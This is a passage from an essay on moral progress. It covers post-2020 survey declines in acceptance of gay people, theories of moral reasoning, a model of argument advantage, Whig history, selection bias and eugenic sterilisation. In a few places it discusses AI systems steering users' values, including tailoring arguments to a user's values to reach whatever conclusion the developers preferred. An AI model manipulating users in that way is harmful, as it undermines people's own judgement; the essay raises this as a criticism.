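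The forecast came from a statistical model fitted to the monthly averages from 2007 to 2020. Such a model separates the seasonal pattern from the longer movement, estimates how much each month depends on the months before it, and extends these regularities into the future. The method had a good record, because a forecast built on data up to 2015 had closely matched the next few years. This time it did worse:

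| Average bias against gay people | Forecast, start of 2021 | Forecast, end of 2024 | Observed, start of 2021 | Observed, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit score | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Explicit scale (−3 to +3) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Calculated from unrounded values, the explicit average rose by about 10% and the implicit one by 9%. These percentages are large because the starting values were so low. Each average rose by about a hundredth of a point. The explicit average had fallen from 0.61 in 2007, so the rise reversed about a fiftieth of that fall.

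The forecast's failure is also smaller than it first appears. The model gave a range expected to contain 80% of the observed months. For the explicit measure, 94% of months fell inside that range, so people's stated preferences did not really contradict the model. The implicit results fit worse, with 63% of months inside the 80% range, though nearly all fell inside the wider 95% range. It is safer to say that the decline in bias stopped than that bias surged.

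The averages combine larger shifts in opposite directions. Among conservatives, explicit bias rose from 0.82 to 1.11 and implicit bias from 0.33 to 0.39. Liberals' stated preference for gay people grew stronger, while their implicit scores barely changed.

Bias rose more among younger respondents than older ones, which surprised Charlesworth and colleagues because the young had led the earlier decline in bias. Younger respondents' implicit score rose from 0.02 to 0.07, and their explicit score from −0.17 to −0.01. The measure treats any movement away from gay people as increased bias, so a young person who went from preferring gay people to having no preference counts as more biased. Older respondents changed little but remained far more biased, with an implicit score of 0.27.

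In an UnHerd essay, Bartle (2026) emphasizes this last point and argues that acceptance normally levels off once most people have accepted a change, as it did with divorce and sex outside marriage. This is a fair criticism of headlines about surging homophobia. But Gallup's measure of support for same-sex marriage has dropped another 3 points since Bartle wrote the essay in February, so the argument now fits the polls less well.

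The website's visitors chose to take the test, or a teacher or employer told them to. About two thirds were women, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than two to one. Charlesworth and colleagues reweighted each month's respondents to keep the mix of age, sex, race, education and politics constant, and found similar trends among first-time visitors and among people who came for different reasons. But reweighting can't correct for differences between one year's respondents and another's if the demographic questions don't measure them.

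### Other countries

Acceptance has also fallen in other countries. Ipsos (2026), an international polling company, asks people whether same-sex couples should be able to marry or at least get some other legal recognition. The average share who said yes across 23 countries fell from 74% in 2021 to 66% in 2026. In the United States the share fell from 72% to 67%, and in Britain from 82% to 76%, while in France it rose from 74% to 76%. In Peru it fell from 68% to 46%, nearly all in one year, but without Peru the average would still have fallen by about 7 points.

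American support also fell earlier. In these surveys it had already dropped to 65% by 2024 and has since recovered slightly, while three quarters of the fall in the international average came after 2024. The surveys use online samples that over-represent educated city dwellers in several poorer countries, so small differences between countries mean little. Still, American politics alone leaves much of the decline unexplained.

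Britain has the longest comparable record. In the British Social Attitudes survey, 17% of people called same-sex relationships "never wrong" in 1983 and 67% did in 2022, as Bartle notes. Acceptance first fell in the 1980s, as it did in the United States, and by 1987 only about one person in ten accepted such relationships, according to Elks. Elks also reported a small dip in 2019 that could have been chance.

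### Why acceptance fell

The split between the parties suggests that people took cues from political leaders. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders attacked diversity programmes, and its senior editor Jeffrey Jones told Axios that the 2024 election campaign may have contributed (*Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*, 2026). The campaign can't have started the decline, because the sharpest drop in moral acceptance came between May 2022 and May 2023.

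Conservative leaders also gave mixed cues. The Republican Party removed its opposition to same-sex marriage from its platform in 2024, according to a guest essay in The New York Times, *How the Gay Rights Movement Radicalized and Lost Its Way* (2025). But in 2025 the Southern Baptist Convention called for the reversal of *Obergefell*, and lawmakers in at least 11 states have recently introduced measures calling for a ban on same-sex marriage, according to *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026). Most of these measures stalled, and politicians may have been following Republican voters as much as leading them.

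Republican politicians campaigned much harder on transgender issues than on gay ones. Since 2021, most Republican-controlled states have passed laws on medical treatment for transgender minors, school bathrooms or girls' sports. *Transgender Attitudes and Anti-Democratic Sentiment After the 2024 Election* (Rodger and Wolbrecht, 2026) describes transgender people as a central target of a wider conservative campaign against "gender ideology". The share of Republicans who told Gallup that changing one's gender is morally acceptable fell from 22% in 2021 to 5% in 2026. Perhaps some of this hostility spread to gay people, whom both activists and opponents often group with transgender people.

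Charlesworth and colleagues tested that idea by checking whether bias against transgender people tended to rise a few months before bias against gay people. It did not, although the two often rose in the same month. Internet searches about "sexual grooming", a term that some conservatives used to accuse gay people of recruiting children, also did not predict later bias. These results are evidence against a slow spillover, but they provide little evidence about a fast one, because the test looked for delays of one to six months and a single news story could have moved both attitudes within days.

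The researchers suggest a broader explanation, that the pandemic, economic insecurity and political conflict frightened people, and that politicians and social media turned the fear into hostility towards other groups. This would fit the timing, since implicit bias against gay people on their website began to rise in mid-2020, about two years before acceptance began to fall in Gallup's polls. It would also explain why bias over race, skin tone, age, disability and body weight rose too. But they proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and they did not measure anyone's fears or what anyone read online. Liberals lived through the same pandemic, and their stated attitudes to gay people kept improving. Stress may have mattered, but something else must have determined which people became more hostile to gay people, and partisan politics is the obvious candidate.

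Cox, Grace and Shields (2026), in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*, offer a less gloomy account. They argue that people see less need to help a group they think has become influential. In 2021, six in ten Americans expected gay and lesbian people to gain influence under President Joe Biden, and the share of Americans who wanted more done to secure equal rights for gay people fell from 50% in 2020 to 39% in 2025. They call this a "recalibration" rather than a collapse. Their account explains why people might lose interest in further reform, but it explains less well why Republicans would turn against same-sex marriage, which had been legal nationwide since 2015.

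Acceptance probably did not fall because Americans had too little contact with gay people. The share of Americans who identify as LGBTQ rose from 4% in 2016 to 10% in 2025, according to PRRI, and the country now has more than 800,000 married same-sex couples. Americans had more chances than ever to know a gay person while acceptance was falling. Contact may still have limited the decline.

### What a long trend can prove

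In 2020, anyone forecasting American opinion on gay people had 13 years of monthly data, a model that had already passed one test, and 25 years of polls that agreed with the model. Its prediction still went wrong almost immediately. Charlesworth and colleagues have since updated the model with the new data, and its range for explicit bias now runs from no bias at all to a doubling within 27 years, which shows how little can be predicted from the past trend.

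The permissive version of the argument from history needs some way to tell which of today's sacred values are mistaken. The direction of public opinion is an unreliable guide, because even a long trend can stop. In 2020, after decades of rising acceptance of gay people, developers could have reasoned that an AI system encouraging acceptance would only speed up a change that was going to happen anyway. Much of the country then stopped becoming more accepting.

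Even a correct forecast would not have justified the steering. Anyone who treats 26 years of rising support as evidence that same-sex marriage is right has to treat the fall from 71% to 65% since 2022 as evidence that it is wrong, and hardly any supporter would accept that. Supporters have better arguments, about what marriage is for and how gay couples live, and the decline doesn't weaken them. Traditionalists can't use the decline as proof either, because almost two thirds of Americans still disagree with them and nobody has shown that better arguments caused the shift. A change driven by party loyalty or fear would be moral drift, even if it happened to move people towards the truth.

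## Whether moral reasoning caused these changes

Whether a change in values is moral drift depends partly on whether good reasons produced it. Since about 2010, many philosophers and psychologists have argued that reasoning led people to reject slavery, racism and hostility to gay people. Others credit honour, safety or social struggle. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) examined the arguments for the first view and concluded that nobody yet knows whether reasoning causes moral progress. The people they criticise include the psychologist Steven Pinker, who in 2011 credited past improvements partly to "a rise in the quality of everyone's thinking".

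### Treating like cases alike

The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell developed the most detailed theory of this kind in *A Better Ape* (2022). They call the mechanism consistency reasoning. Suppose a woman is happy that her widowed seventy-year-old father has married a woman his own age, but thinks it wrong for a gay colleague to marry his partner, because marriage is for having children. Then she notices that her father's marriage won't produce children either, and she can find no other difference that matters to her. She dislikes judging similar cases differently, so she gives up the judgement she finds harder to defend.

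This kind of reasoning suits sacred values better than weighing costs and benefits, because people can compare two cases without trading a value off against anything else. But finding an inconsistency doesn't settle which judgement to give up. The woman could decide that her father should have stayed single, or agree with Girgis, Anderson and George that the cases differ after all. Kumar and Campbell answer that people tend to reason towards inclusion and equality when they have accurate beliefs about what others are like and how they suffer, and when institutions let them reason together. They expect such progress to last longer than progress made by copying prestigious people.

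An older objection is that people mostly judge first and reason afterwards. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that people condemn acts such as eating a dog that is already dead but struggle to explain why. He then compared moral reasoning to a lawyer building a case. May and Kumar (2018), in *Moral Reasoning and Emotion*, reply that the people Haidt studied may have reasoned unconsciously, and that these people sensibly assume such acts do psychological harm.

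May and Kumar also describe experiments in which people had to give a reward either to themselves or to a stranger. About 90% of those who could toss a coin in private ended up with the reward. Those who tossed the coin and ignored the result still rated their decision as more moral than people who had taken the reward without tossing one. Like Anderson's slaveholders, they had reasoned, but the new moral belief they reached was worse than the old one.

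### Honour and safety

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah observes that the arguments against duelling, foot-binding and slavery were familiar long before the practices ended. In his account, they ended when people came to see them as dishonourable. Chinese reformers in the 1890s were ashamed of how foot-binding made their country look abroad. They founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, so that girls with natural feet could still find husbands. Appiah also argues that British workers opposed slavery partly because it insulted manual labour and therefore insulted them.

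Honour helps to explain why people finally act on a judgement they have held for years, which consistency reasoning does not explain. But honour had also kept men fighting duels. Its effect depends on whose respect people want, and the group whose respect they want may be wrong. Honour can also work with reasoning. The philosopher Agnes Tam, whom Rehren and Blunden cite, thinks abolitionists succeeded by giving Britons reasons to redefine British honour.

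In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell emphasise living conditions. They argue that people who face disease, violence or scarcity tend to restrict their moral concern to their own group, while people who live in safety can extend it more widely. Reasoning still has a role in their account, because safety gives people more opportunity to use it. If they are right, progress can reverse when people feel threatened. Charlesworth and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the rise in bias after 2020. Buchanan and Powell report in *Reply to Comments* that some critics question whether greater inclusion is progress.

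A good argument can also go unheard. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham favoured votes for women but left them out of his proposals for fear of ridicule, and he never published his essays against the criminalisation of sodomy. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, a forum post, uses his silence to argue that philosophical and social progress are separate. It suggests that the contraceptive pill did more for gay rights, by helping to start the sexual revolution. A commenter replies that economic conditions may limit which moral ideas people can act on, but that ideas still influence their choices within those limits. This is more plausible than attributing moral change entirely to ideas or entirely to economic conditions.

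### Direct and indirect causes

Moral reasoning is a direct cause of moral progress if enough people reason their way to better beliefs to change society. It is an indirect cause if only a few people do so and their conclusions spread by other means, such as law, rhetoric, prestige or pressure to conform. Rehren and Blunden dispute only the evidence that reasoning is a direct cause, the role most of its defenders claim for it. They also ask how much of the change reasoning would have to explain to be important. It may have mattered if it was the main cause of 10% of the changes of mind about gay people, but probably didn't if the figure was half a percent.

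Defenders argue that reasoning is a powerful way to change moral beliefs, and so a plausible cause of past changes. Rehren and Blunden call this argument the "general line". Kumar and Campbell support it with three papers on trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone either diverts it towards one person or pushes one person in front of it. Participants were more likely to rate the two acts alike if they read about the push first. Kumar and Campbell infer that the participants had noticed the similarity and made their judgements consistent.

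None of these studies measured consistency reasoning, and other psychologists have explained the results differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* lists such order effects among lapses of clear thinking. The stories are about sacrificing lives, while the historical changes were mostly about equality and who counts morally. The effect was also small. In one study, reading about the push before the diversion changed ratings of the diversion by half a point on a seven-point scale, whereas someone who stops believing that slavery is just has reversed their view. Wider research on reasoning has the same weaknesses, as a review by Rehren found that nearly 80% of studies used dilemmas of this sort and that most found no significant effect when they encouraged or inhibited reflection.

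Small effects could add up if people reasoned about a subject often and each change lasted. But Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has followed people over time to test this.

### The historical episodes

The "specific line" argues from history. Its defenders first try to show that better factual knowledge, or public moral argument, caused people's moral beliefs to improve. Then they argue that reasoning was the link. Rehren and Blunden find problems at each stage:

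- **Access is not belief.** Kumar and Campbell mostly show that accurate information became easier to get. The internet did the same for science, yet average scientific knowledge has barely moved.
- **The same people must have changed.** Suppose 30% of a population learns the truth about slavery and a different 30% turns against it. Both totals rise, but nobody has reasoned from the facts to the moral conclusion.
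- **The order may be reversed.** People may seek out facts about a group after they have warmed to it, and public speakers may join a cause that is already winning.
- **Something else may cause both.** People who carry a phone in their breast pocket might have more lung cancer because cigarettes fill their other pockets. In the same way, education, prosperity or pressure to conform could improve people's factual and moral beliefs together.
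- **Feelings may be the link.** Learning that others suffer can cause sympathy, guilt or anger. Research on contact suggests that it works mainly by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by adding knowledge.

Rehren and Blunden consider the specific line of argument unworkable for now, because no historical case has the necessary data. Those data would have to track the same people's moral beliefs, their reasoning and the likely confounding factors over time. They are more hopeful about the general line, because psychologists could test consistency reasoning directly and study how often people reason about moral questions in daily life and whether the resulting changes last.

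The surveys that Lee and Mutz used to study same-sex marriage come closer to this standard than any evidence on slavery, because they followed individuals through a period of rapid change. But they measured contact, education and churchgoing, and did not record anyone's reasoning.

The evidence better supports reasoning as an indirect cause than as a direct one. Theologians developed the triple contract through reasoning, and Justice Traynor's reasoning led to the end of California's ban on interracial marriage. Other people could then lend money or marry without understanding the arguments. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer argues more generally that moral progress happens in institutions rather than in individual minds.

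Kumar has since defended reasoning in a paper with the philosopher Joshua May. They accuse pessimists of relying on weak evidence and attacking a caricature, and argue that reasoning works best among people who trust and respect one another. They also count social proof, or taking other people's views as evidence, as a form of reasoning. This makes their claim easier to defend but makes reasoning harder to distinguish from conformity, which Rehren and Blunden treat as a rival explanation.

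### A model in which harm and fairness win

The strongest quantitative evidence that arguments matter comes from researchers in Sweden. Eriksson and Strimling proposed the original model in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion* (2015). It relies on a finding that liberals respond mainly to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while conservatives respond equally to those and to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. A position has an "argument advantage" if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support its opposite.

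Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, give the equations. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged position, *p* the share of everyone who holds it, and *q* the liberals' share of the population. At each step a person has a chance *d* of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. An argument that resonates with a listener who disagrees has a chance *s* of persuading them, and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the size of the advantage. Then:

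Change in *l* = *ds*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]

Change in *c* = *dsq*(*l* − *c*)

Suppose half of 1,000 liberals and half of 1,000 conservatives hold the position, and *a* is 0.6. At each step, one person in ten hears an argument, and every argument that resonates persuades. Of the 500 liberal opponents, 50 hear an argument, 25 of them from a supporter, and all 25 switch. Of the 500 liberal supporters, 25 hear an opponent, but only 10 switch, so liberal support grows by 15 people. Among conservatives, 25 switch in each direction, so their support stays the same at first. After that, conservatives meet slightly more supporters than opponents, and their support begins to rise too.

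So both groups should eventually move the same way, and faster when the advantage is larger or liberals are more numerous. Strimling and colleagues tested this with 33 moral questions from international surveys covering 94 societies. They asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments could support each side, and compared the answers with how fast opinion had moved. Some of the results, with odds meaning the number who agree divided by the number who don't:

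| Position | Argument advantage | Odds after ten years, as a multiple of the starting odds |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 1.9 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | 0.8 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 1.4 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | 1.7 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | 0.7 |

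Across all 33 questions, the correlation between advantage and change was 0.63, so the advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation in change. In the analyses the researchers had planned in advance, the correlation was 0.87 for one set of ten questions and 0.54 for another of fifteen. Opinion also moved faster towards the advantaged side in societies that relied more on harm and fairness. The model clearly failed on immigrants' rights, perhaps because migration itself increased.

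This is impressive for such a simple model. The model may have identified which considerations win, but that doesn't show that people changed their minds because of arguments. The participants rated the arguments after most of the change had happened, when the winning side's arguments may have become more familiar. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that growing prosperity and security lead people to care more about individual rights and self-expression. If so, positions supported by concerns about harm and fairness would gain ground even if nobody argued for them. Someone who sees a gay friend suffer can also respond to harm without hearing an argument.

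Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested whether moral arguments change individuals' opinions. They asked 375 Americans about nine issues, including same-sex marriage and pornography, and asked again a week later. Just before the second survey, some participants read a short argument for each position. Arguments from harm and fairness raised agreement by about 9 points more than no argument did, on a scale from −100 to 100, among liberals and conservatives alike. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity changed only conservatives' opinions. The experiment used real moral issues rather than trolley problems, but the change was under 5% of the scale, and Jansson and Strimling did not test whether it lasted. In Kalla and Broockman's canvassing experiment, arguments without stories had no detectable effect.

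### Testing the model against the future

*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) used argument advantages to forecast American opinion in 2021, mostly from 2018 data. The forecasts got the direction of change right for 68% of 60 questions, when guessing would get about half right. Their typical error was 5.4 percentage points, hardly better than the 5.7 from predicting no change. The pandemic had forced the 2021 survey online, and its response rate had fallen from 60% to 17%. Leaving out 14 questions connected with the George Floyd protests and the attack on the Capitol raised the share of correct directions to 76%, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

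The fall in support for same-sex marriage since 2022 is harder for the model to explain. In the model, the changes in the two groups, weighted by group size, add up to a change in overall support of *dsqa* × *l*(1 − *p*), which is never negative. Conservative support also can't fall while it is lower than liberal support. Yet support has fallen overall, and most steeply among Republicans.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024), in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*, expected the gap between liberals and conservatives to widen and then narrow as conservatives caught up. Axios shows that 54% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans supported same-sex marriage in 2004, a gap of 32 points. The gap was 32 points again in 2022 and is now 50. Party is only a rough stand-in for ideology. Democrats have moved in the same direction as Republicans on the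 related question of whether changing one's gender is morally acceptable. Ellerton (2026), in *Gallup Poll*, reports that the share of Democrats who find it acceptable fell from 67% in 2021 to 60%.

The researchers reply that single events have only temporary effects, while arguments exert a constant force. The Institute for Futures Studies' *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* likewise allows that positions based on loyalty, authority or purity can gain ground for a time. A few years of decline can't refute a theory about decades, but no length of decline could refute it unless its defenders say how long a temporary reversal can last. The researchers' published American forecasts run to 2030, which will allow a fairer test.

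The decline in Republican support for same-sex marriage is also relevant to Kumar and Campbell's claim that reasoned progress lasts. If most Republicans who accepted it had reasoned their way to that view, a change in political mood should not have moved them so easily. Perhaps many had followed friends, the law or their party, and withdrew their support when those influences changed.

### What an AI system would be copying

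An AI system that argues with millions of people about their values would be relying on reasoning to change those values directly, the role for which the historical evidence is weakest. Its arguments might still succeed, but its defenders would need evidence about AI systems rather than about abolition or marriage. Rehren and Blunden note that reasoning appeals to theorists partly because it is easier to influence than most other possible causes of moral change. That also makes reasoning a convenient explanation for AI developers to believe, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is correct.

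Using AI to help a judge, a theologian or a campaigner find an inconsistency would be closer to the indirect route. They would still have to persuade colleagues, courts or voters. Strimling told the science magazine Nautilus that effective arguments move opinion only if people are discussing the question. A chatbot could help start such discussions without taking a side.

An argument advantage also doesn't show which side is right. It measures which positions harm, fairness and liberty support, and someone who holds the wholeness of the dead body sacred may deny that these are all that matters. People can also find harm and fairness arguments for very different causes. Jansson and Strimling wrote them for banning pornography and protecting military budgets as well as for same-sex marriage. They suggest that moral arguments may work because the arguments "feel right" to people who already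 hold the matching values. An AI system that knew a user's values could choose arguments that fit them to support whatever conclusion its makers preferred.

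## Hindsight and selection in the choice of historical cases

Consistency reasoning, honour and safety are rival explanations of much the same list of changes, chiefly the end of slavery, the decline of racism and the acceptance of gay people. Writers on moral progress chose these changes because they approve of them. Choosing cases this way can lead people to judge the past by standards that the changes themselves produced, to remember the campaigns that turned out well and forget the others, and to overlook sacred values that people rightly refused to give up.

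### Whig history

The English historian Herbert Butterfield gave the classic account of judging the past by the present in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). The Whigs were a British political party that favoured Parliament over the king, and historians who sympathised with them told English history as a long advance towards the liberties of their own day. Butterfield objected that these historians sorted people into friends and enemies of progress by how modern their ideas looked, and praised revolutions "provided they have been successful". He also objected that they drew a line from Martin Luther through the Whigs to modern liberty and mistook it for a chain of causes.

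The Quakers who opposed the slave trade in 1787 would have been appalled by same-sex marriage and were not trying to bring about the present, even though it is easy to draw a line from them through *Loving* to *Obergefell*. Butterfield thought historians should ask why people in the sixteenth century persecuted one another, rather than whom to thank for religious liberty. According to an essay from the American Historical Association, he helped historians distrust stories whose moral clarity comes from interpreting the past in light of present politics.

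Haughton (2025), in *Dispelling 'das Herbert Butterfieldproblem'*, argues that Butterfield accepted that progress happens and attacked only histories that give one party the credit. In Haughton's reading, Butterfield believed that progress comes from the clash between parties and fully satisfies none of them. That describes the emancipation act of 1833 quite well, since abolitionists disliked the compensation and planters disliked the emancipation. It is harder to see what the planters contributed to the result, other than the cost of compensation and the delay.

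### The random walk

In *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls a dialogue he wrote in which one character cites the end of slavery and the spread of democracy as evidence of moral progress. The other replies that if progress means becoming more like the present, even values that change at random will show progress.

Suppose a society's position on some question moves one step to the left or right each generation, and a coin toss decides which. After two generations it is equally likely to be back where it started or two steps away, so the squared distance averages (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. The average squared distance after *n* generations is *n*, because the steps are independent and their effects on one another cancel out. If *x*ₜ is the position in generation *t*, and *T* is the present generation, then:

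Expected value of (*x*ₜ − *x*_T)² = *T* − *t*

The typical distance is the square root of the number of generations. Someone looking back would find that people 100 generations ago were about ten steps away, people 25 generations ago about five, and people four generations ago about two. The ancestors would seem to have been approaching today's values all along. But every generation would see the same pattern, whatever values the coin flips had produced, and its descendants would move away from those values at the same rate. Yudkowsky jokes about someone who extends this trend and predicts that the future will differ from the present even less than the present does.

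A commenter on his post suggests counting reversals. If each step were a coin toss, it would have a 50% chance of reversing the one before. If each step had an 80% chance of going in one fixed direction, 32% of steps would be reversals (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The long, steady rise in American approval of interracial marriage does not look like a coin toss. But out of several hundred random walks, a few will climb steeply by luck, and those are the ones people notice. Opinion on same-sex marriage, for example, moved more than opinion on any other question in Rosenfeld's comparison. A fair test would require choosing the questions before anyone knew how the answers would change.

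Some values may change direction more often than others. Views about how much people owe their cousins, or when honesty should give way to tact, have no obvious long-run trend. A steady trend is not necessarily an improvement either, because a society can also become steadily crueller.

The essay *Value evolution* goes further and argues that no evidence could ever show that values have improved. A society that judged other values to be better would already have adopted them, so every society will rank its own values first. This is too strong, because people sometimes adopt a new value, live with the results and conclude that the older value was better, as many Americans did about compulsory sterilisation. The sceptic can reply that they made this judgement using the values they held at the time. That is true, but people also judge old scientific theories using their current beliefs, and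 few conclude from this that science can't improve.

### Counting only the remembered campaigns

Even someone with a perfect standard of right and wrong could draw the wrong lesson from a biased set of cases. Suppose, for illustration, that reformers launched 100 campaigns against protected values and 30 were improvements. People later remember 90% of the good campaigns as moral reform, but only 10% of the bad ones. They forget the other bad ones, or think of them as fads or persecutions.

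| | Remembered as moral reform | Not remembered as such | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Mistakes | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| All campaigns | 34 | 66 | 100 |

Of the 34 remembered campaigns, 27 (79%) look good, compared with 30% of all campaigns. This difference is due to selection bias, which arises when the way people pick cases is connected with the conclusion.

In this example, good campaigns are nine times as likely as bad ones to be remembered as reform, so the odds that a remembered campaign was good are nine times the odds for all campaigns. If only 10 of the 100 campaigns had been improvements, people would remember nine good ones and nine bad ones as reform. A long list of admired reforms is therefore compatible with reformers being wrong most of the time. Anyone who knew how often good and bad campaigns are remembered as reform could correct for this bias, but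 nobody knows those rates.

The permissive version of the argument from history depends on pressure doing more good than harm, and the cases people remember make that outcome seem more common than it has been. Critics of moral engineering also select cases, and a list of only disasters would mislead in the opposite direction.

### Eugenic sterilisation

Eugenics was a movement to improve the population by controlling who had children. Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* (Tabery, Novak and colleagues, 2023) reports that 32 states adopted sterilisation programmes and sterilised more than 60,000 people. Teaching American History's introduction to *Buck v. Bell* puts the total at almost 70,000, about 20,000 of them in California.

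Leonard's *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism* shows that eugenics had wide support among educated people, including the economist Irving Fisher, the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger, the socialists Sidney Webb and George Bernard Shaw, and leading geneticists. President Theodore Roosevelt shared their fear that the "unfit" were outbreeding everyone else. Progressive economists used eugenic arguments to support minimum wages, which they hoped would keep people they considered unfit out of work. A 1911 survey in an economics journal described eugenics as one of the most hopeful uses of science in social reform.

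Compulsory sterilisation violated something close to a protected value. *The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913), a medical article, acknowledged that many doctors thought insanity and "feeble-mindedness" were hereditary. It also warned that sterilisation would take away the natural right to have children, which the law had always preserved.

The US Supreme Court removed the main legal obstacle to compulsory sterilisation in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Virginia wanted to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman it had committed to an institution for "epileptics and feeble-minded" people, where her mother also lived. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes noted that the state's law provided for notice, a hearing and appeals. He then argued that a country that could ask its best citizens to die for it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who weakened it. The principle behind compulsory vaccination, he wrote,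 was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". Holmes was reframing the operation as a form of public duty that Americans already accepted. Seven justices agreed with him, including the progressive Louis Brandeis. Pierce Butler, the only Catholic on the Court, dissented without giving reasons.

Holmes's opinion assumed that Buck, her mother and her baby were all "imbeciles". Buck later said she had become pregnant after a rape, and her daughter made the honour roll at school. *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* notes that the Court has never overturned the ruling.

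Utah's institutions sterilised at least 830 people between 1925 and 1974. Among those whose age Tabery and colleagues could establish, the most common age group was 15 to 19. One of the first people sterilised was a teenage girl who had told a local religious leader in 1928 that a relative was repeatedly raping her. He didn't believe her, and the state hospital diagnosed her as a "moron" and sterilised her.

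### Other reforms that people came to regret

Prohibition, the American ban on making and selling alcohol, took effect in January 1920. Churches, women's groups and many progressives had campaigned for it on behalf of families whose fathers spent their wages on drink. After years of smuggling and gang violence, the country repealed it in December 1933. It is an example of a failed moral reform, but a weaker example of an attack on a sacred value, because few Americans held drinking sacred.

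Boarding schools for Native American children fit the pattern better. The army officer Richard Henry Pratt opened the best-known one in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, in 1879. Officials sent thousands of children to these schools, often against their parents' wishes, and teachers forbade them to speak their own languages or practise their religions. Many white reformers thought this was the humane alternative to war. They were educated, well-meaning outsiders who pressed people to give up sacred values for their own good. President Joe Biden formally apologised for the schools in 2024.

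### Sacred values that held

Historians can easily overlook cases where people refused to give up a sacred value under pressure, because there is no change to explain. Catholic opposition to eugenic sterilisation is one example. Leon (2004), in *A Human Being, and Not a Mere Social Factor*, found that of the six states where more than half of American Catholics lived, only New York and New Jersey passed sterilisation laws, and courts struck both down.

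Catholics had not always agreed about sterilisation. Around 1911, some theologians argued that it was a grave mutilation that no good result could justify, while others thought the state could impose it on criminals it considered defective. In *The Progress of Eugenical Sterilization*, the eugenicist Popenoe cited with approval a Catholic theologian, Joseph Mayer, who had tentatively concluded that eugenic sterilisation was compatible with the Church's principles. Pope Pius XI rejected Mayer's view in *Casti Connubii* (1930), which denied that governments had any direct power over the bodies of people who had committed no crime.

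In public the campaigners argued mostly on other grounds. John Burke, who ran the American bishops' national organisation, told them that the Church's authority was "only an opinion" to outsiders. He recommended sending doctors and lawyers to legislative hearings with clinical evidence that mental deficiency was not mainly hereditary. The campaigners seem to have objected for moral reasons and then found scientific reasons to persuade others. Although their case was good, the way they built it fits Haidt's comparison of moral reasoning to a lawyer building a case.

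People also use hindsight to pick out those who resisted. The 1930 encyclical that defended Carrie Buck's right to have children also called for "the due subjection of wife to husband" and condemned abortion even to save a woman's life. By the standards of most Americans today, a Catholic who followed it faithfully would have been right about sterilisation and wrong about women. The encyclical presented both teachings with the same authority and much the same confidence.

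The ban on torture began as a revision and later became a sacred value. In the early seventeenth century, European courts used torture in most criminal trials, according to a historian quoted in *Vindicating Moral Progress?* on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Reformers such as Beccaria attacked the practice, and most European governments gave it up in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. A 1984 United Nations treaty allows no exceptions to the ban, even in war.

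After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the American government authorised waterboarding, which simulates drowning. Some lawyers proposed letting judges permit torture when it might prevent an attack. They were offering a tragic trade-off between the ban on torture and innocent lives, and many educated people found it reasonable. Torture remained illegal, and in 2015 Congress restricted government interrogators to methods listed in an army manual. But officials had already broken the ban, and many Americans tell pollsters that torture is sometimes justified. Those who think the ban is right have to count its survival in law as a case in which people did well to resist clever arguments.

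Eugenics is also a problem for the cautionary version of the argument, which relies on openness, many independent voices and slow change to protect people from moral error. Eugenicists argued in public, came from across the political spectrum and took decades to get their way, and Virginia even gave Buck a hearing and two appeals before sterilising her. Openness did help Catholic campaigners defeat sterilisation bills in some states, so it may limit the damage from a moral error without preventing the error.

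### Can anything independent identify progress?

One reply to the problem of hindsight is to judge a change by standards that existed before it. The Golden Rule is much older than abolitionism, and slavery violates it. The Blog of the APA suggests using values that researchers have found in many cultures, such as caring for family, returning favours and dividing things fairly. By those values slavery and Carrie Buck's sterilisation both look wrong. But respect for property is on the same list, and slaveholders relied on it. Eugenicists appealed to the welfare of future generations, which almost everyone still values. Older standards therefore show that people did not need hindsight to condemn slavery or eugenics, but they do not show which standard should take priority when they conflict.

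The testimony of those harmed is a better guide. Enslaved people ran away and rebelled, interracial couples asked to marry, and a teenage boy in Utah objected violently when he learned he was to be sterilised, because he wanted children. Anyone who had taken such evidence seriously in 1927 would have had a strong reason to oppose sterilisation. But it is easy to discredit witnesses in advance. Holmes wrote that the people concerned often did not feel such sacrifices to be sacrifices, and Utah did not require the patient's own signature on a consent form. Testimony is also less decisive when harm falls on both sides, as with Prohibition, where drinkers' wives had as much harm to report as drinkers, and it does not help in deciding when a potential organ donor is dead.

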